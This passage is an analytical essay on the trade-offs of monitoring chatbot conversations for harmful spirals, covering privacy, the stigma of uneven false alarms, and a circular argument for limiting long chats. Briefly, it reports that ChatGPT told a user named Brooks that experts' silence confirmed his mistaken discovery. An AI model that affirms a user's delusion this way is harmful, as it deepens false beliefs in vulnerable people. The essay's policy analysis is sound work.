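People tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. A record that lets an auditor reconstruct three weeks of someone's life would let a thief, an employer or an opposing lawyer do the same. Users who know that someone may read their messages may stop writing about what troubles them most, so monitoring would miss the cases it is meant to find. The Stanford researchers acknowledge that privacy concerns could hinder the use of their detection filters.

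Companies can reduce this loss of privacy. Software can look for escalation without anyone reading the messages, as in Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations. A reviewer could see only the flagged part at first and would have to give a reason to open the rest. Companies could also delete unflagged records after a set period, although it must be longer than a typical spiral. Brooks's spiral lasted about three weeks, so a company that deleted everything after seven days would have lost the innocent question about pi that started it.

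Another option is to leave the full record with the user, who can show it to a friend, a doctor or a court. We know so much about Brooks because he handed over his chat history. But this fails when the user can't or won't share the record, as with Stein-Erik Soelberg, whose estate had to ask for his last conversations. The case for a company-held record is strongest for an agent's actions, because they affect other people. If an agent gives notice on a tenant's flat, the landlord has an interest in knowing who decided that, but no claim to read the tenant's conversations.

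### Stigma and unequal errors

Bye and Kuhlmann argue that companies, regulators and clinicians treat users who have long or personal exchanges with chatbots as naive or deluded until they prove otherwise. They accept that the harms to vulnerable people are real, but object that these groups override users' accounts of their own experience without showing that they have grounds to. They add that many of these users, including some who are autistic or otherwise neurodivergent, know perfectly well what a chatbot is and find that it suits how they think.

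Their example is the retirement of GPT-4o. Users objected that they were losing something they valued, and commentators took the objections as proof of dangerous dependence. If objecting is treated as a symptom of dependence, no objection can count as evidence against it. ChatGPT used the same kind of reasoning when it told Brooks that the experts' silence confirmed his discovery.

False alarms could make this worse, because they won't be spread evenly across users. Suppose that 5 per cent of users write in an intense or unusual way and the detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of their conversations, compared with about 0.5 per cent for everyone else. The overall rate is still about 1 per cent, but about half of all false alarms fall on that 5 per cent of users. If a flag reached an employer or an insurer, it could do the user lasting damage. Bye and Kuhlmann cite experiments in which people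 judged users of AI less competent and less motivated, and even paid to punish them.

One option is to flag the claim rather than the person. For example, the flag "The chatbot's estimate of 200 loaves has no source" helps the baker without implying anything about her state of mind. Users should also be able to see and dispute flags, and flags should expire. Auditors could check whether some groups receive more false alarms than others, but they would need sensitive information about users.

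The concerns about privacy and stigma conflict. A reminder shown to everyone after three hours doesn't require reading any messages, but it implies that every long conversation is suspect. Bye and Kuhlmann point out that doctors who prescribe addictive drugs assess each patient instead of presuming that all of them will become dependent. A chatbot can't assess individuals that way without examining what they write.

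They are less convincing when they say the American laws assume that close relationships with AI are pathological. For adults, California's law requires a notice only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, and it doesn't forbid or limit attachment. New York's law requires a notice to every user of an AI companion, which fits their description somewhat better.

### The circularity argument

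Bye and Kuhlmann also argue that the case for restricting long conversations can manufacture its own evidence. It goes in four steps:

1. Institutions describe long, personal conversations with chatbots as abnormal.
2. Users hide such conversations, and companies make them harder to hold, for example by interrupting them or advising users to start a new chat.
3. Fewer of them appear in the data.
4. Researchers and companies take their rarity as evidence that few people want or need them.

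This is also a feedback loop, in which a classification changes the behaviour it describes. Bye and Kuhlmann add that an institution can err by accepting an unhealthy relationship with a chatbot or by discrediting a healthy one, and that it should weigh the harm from both errors.

The argument doesn't refute the evidence of harm, because Brooks's transcript and the donated logs record long conversations that took place. But it does weaken claims that longer conversations lack benefits. If a company ends most conversations after 200 messages, it can't cite the lack of good outcomes from longer ones as a reason for the limit.

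A company could get better evidence by exempting a random 5 per cent of users from the limit and comparing the two groups. The comparison would measure both the harm the limit prevents and the benefits it takes away, such as finishing useful work or feeling less alone. The company would need users' consent and would have to leave out anyone already showing signs of danger, so it would learn little about the most vulnerable users.
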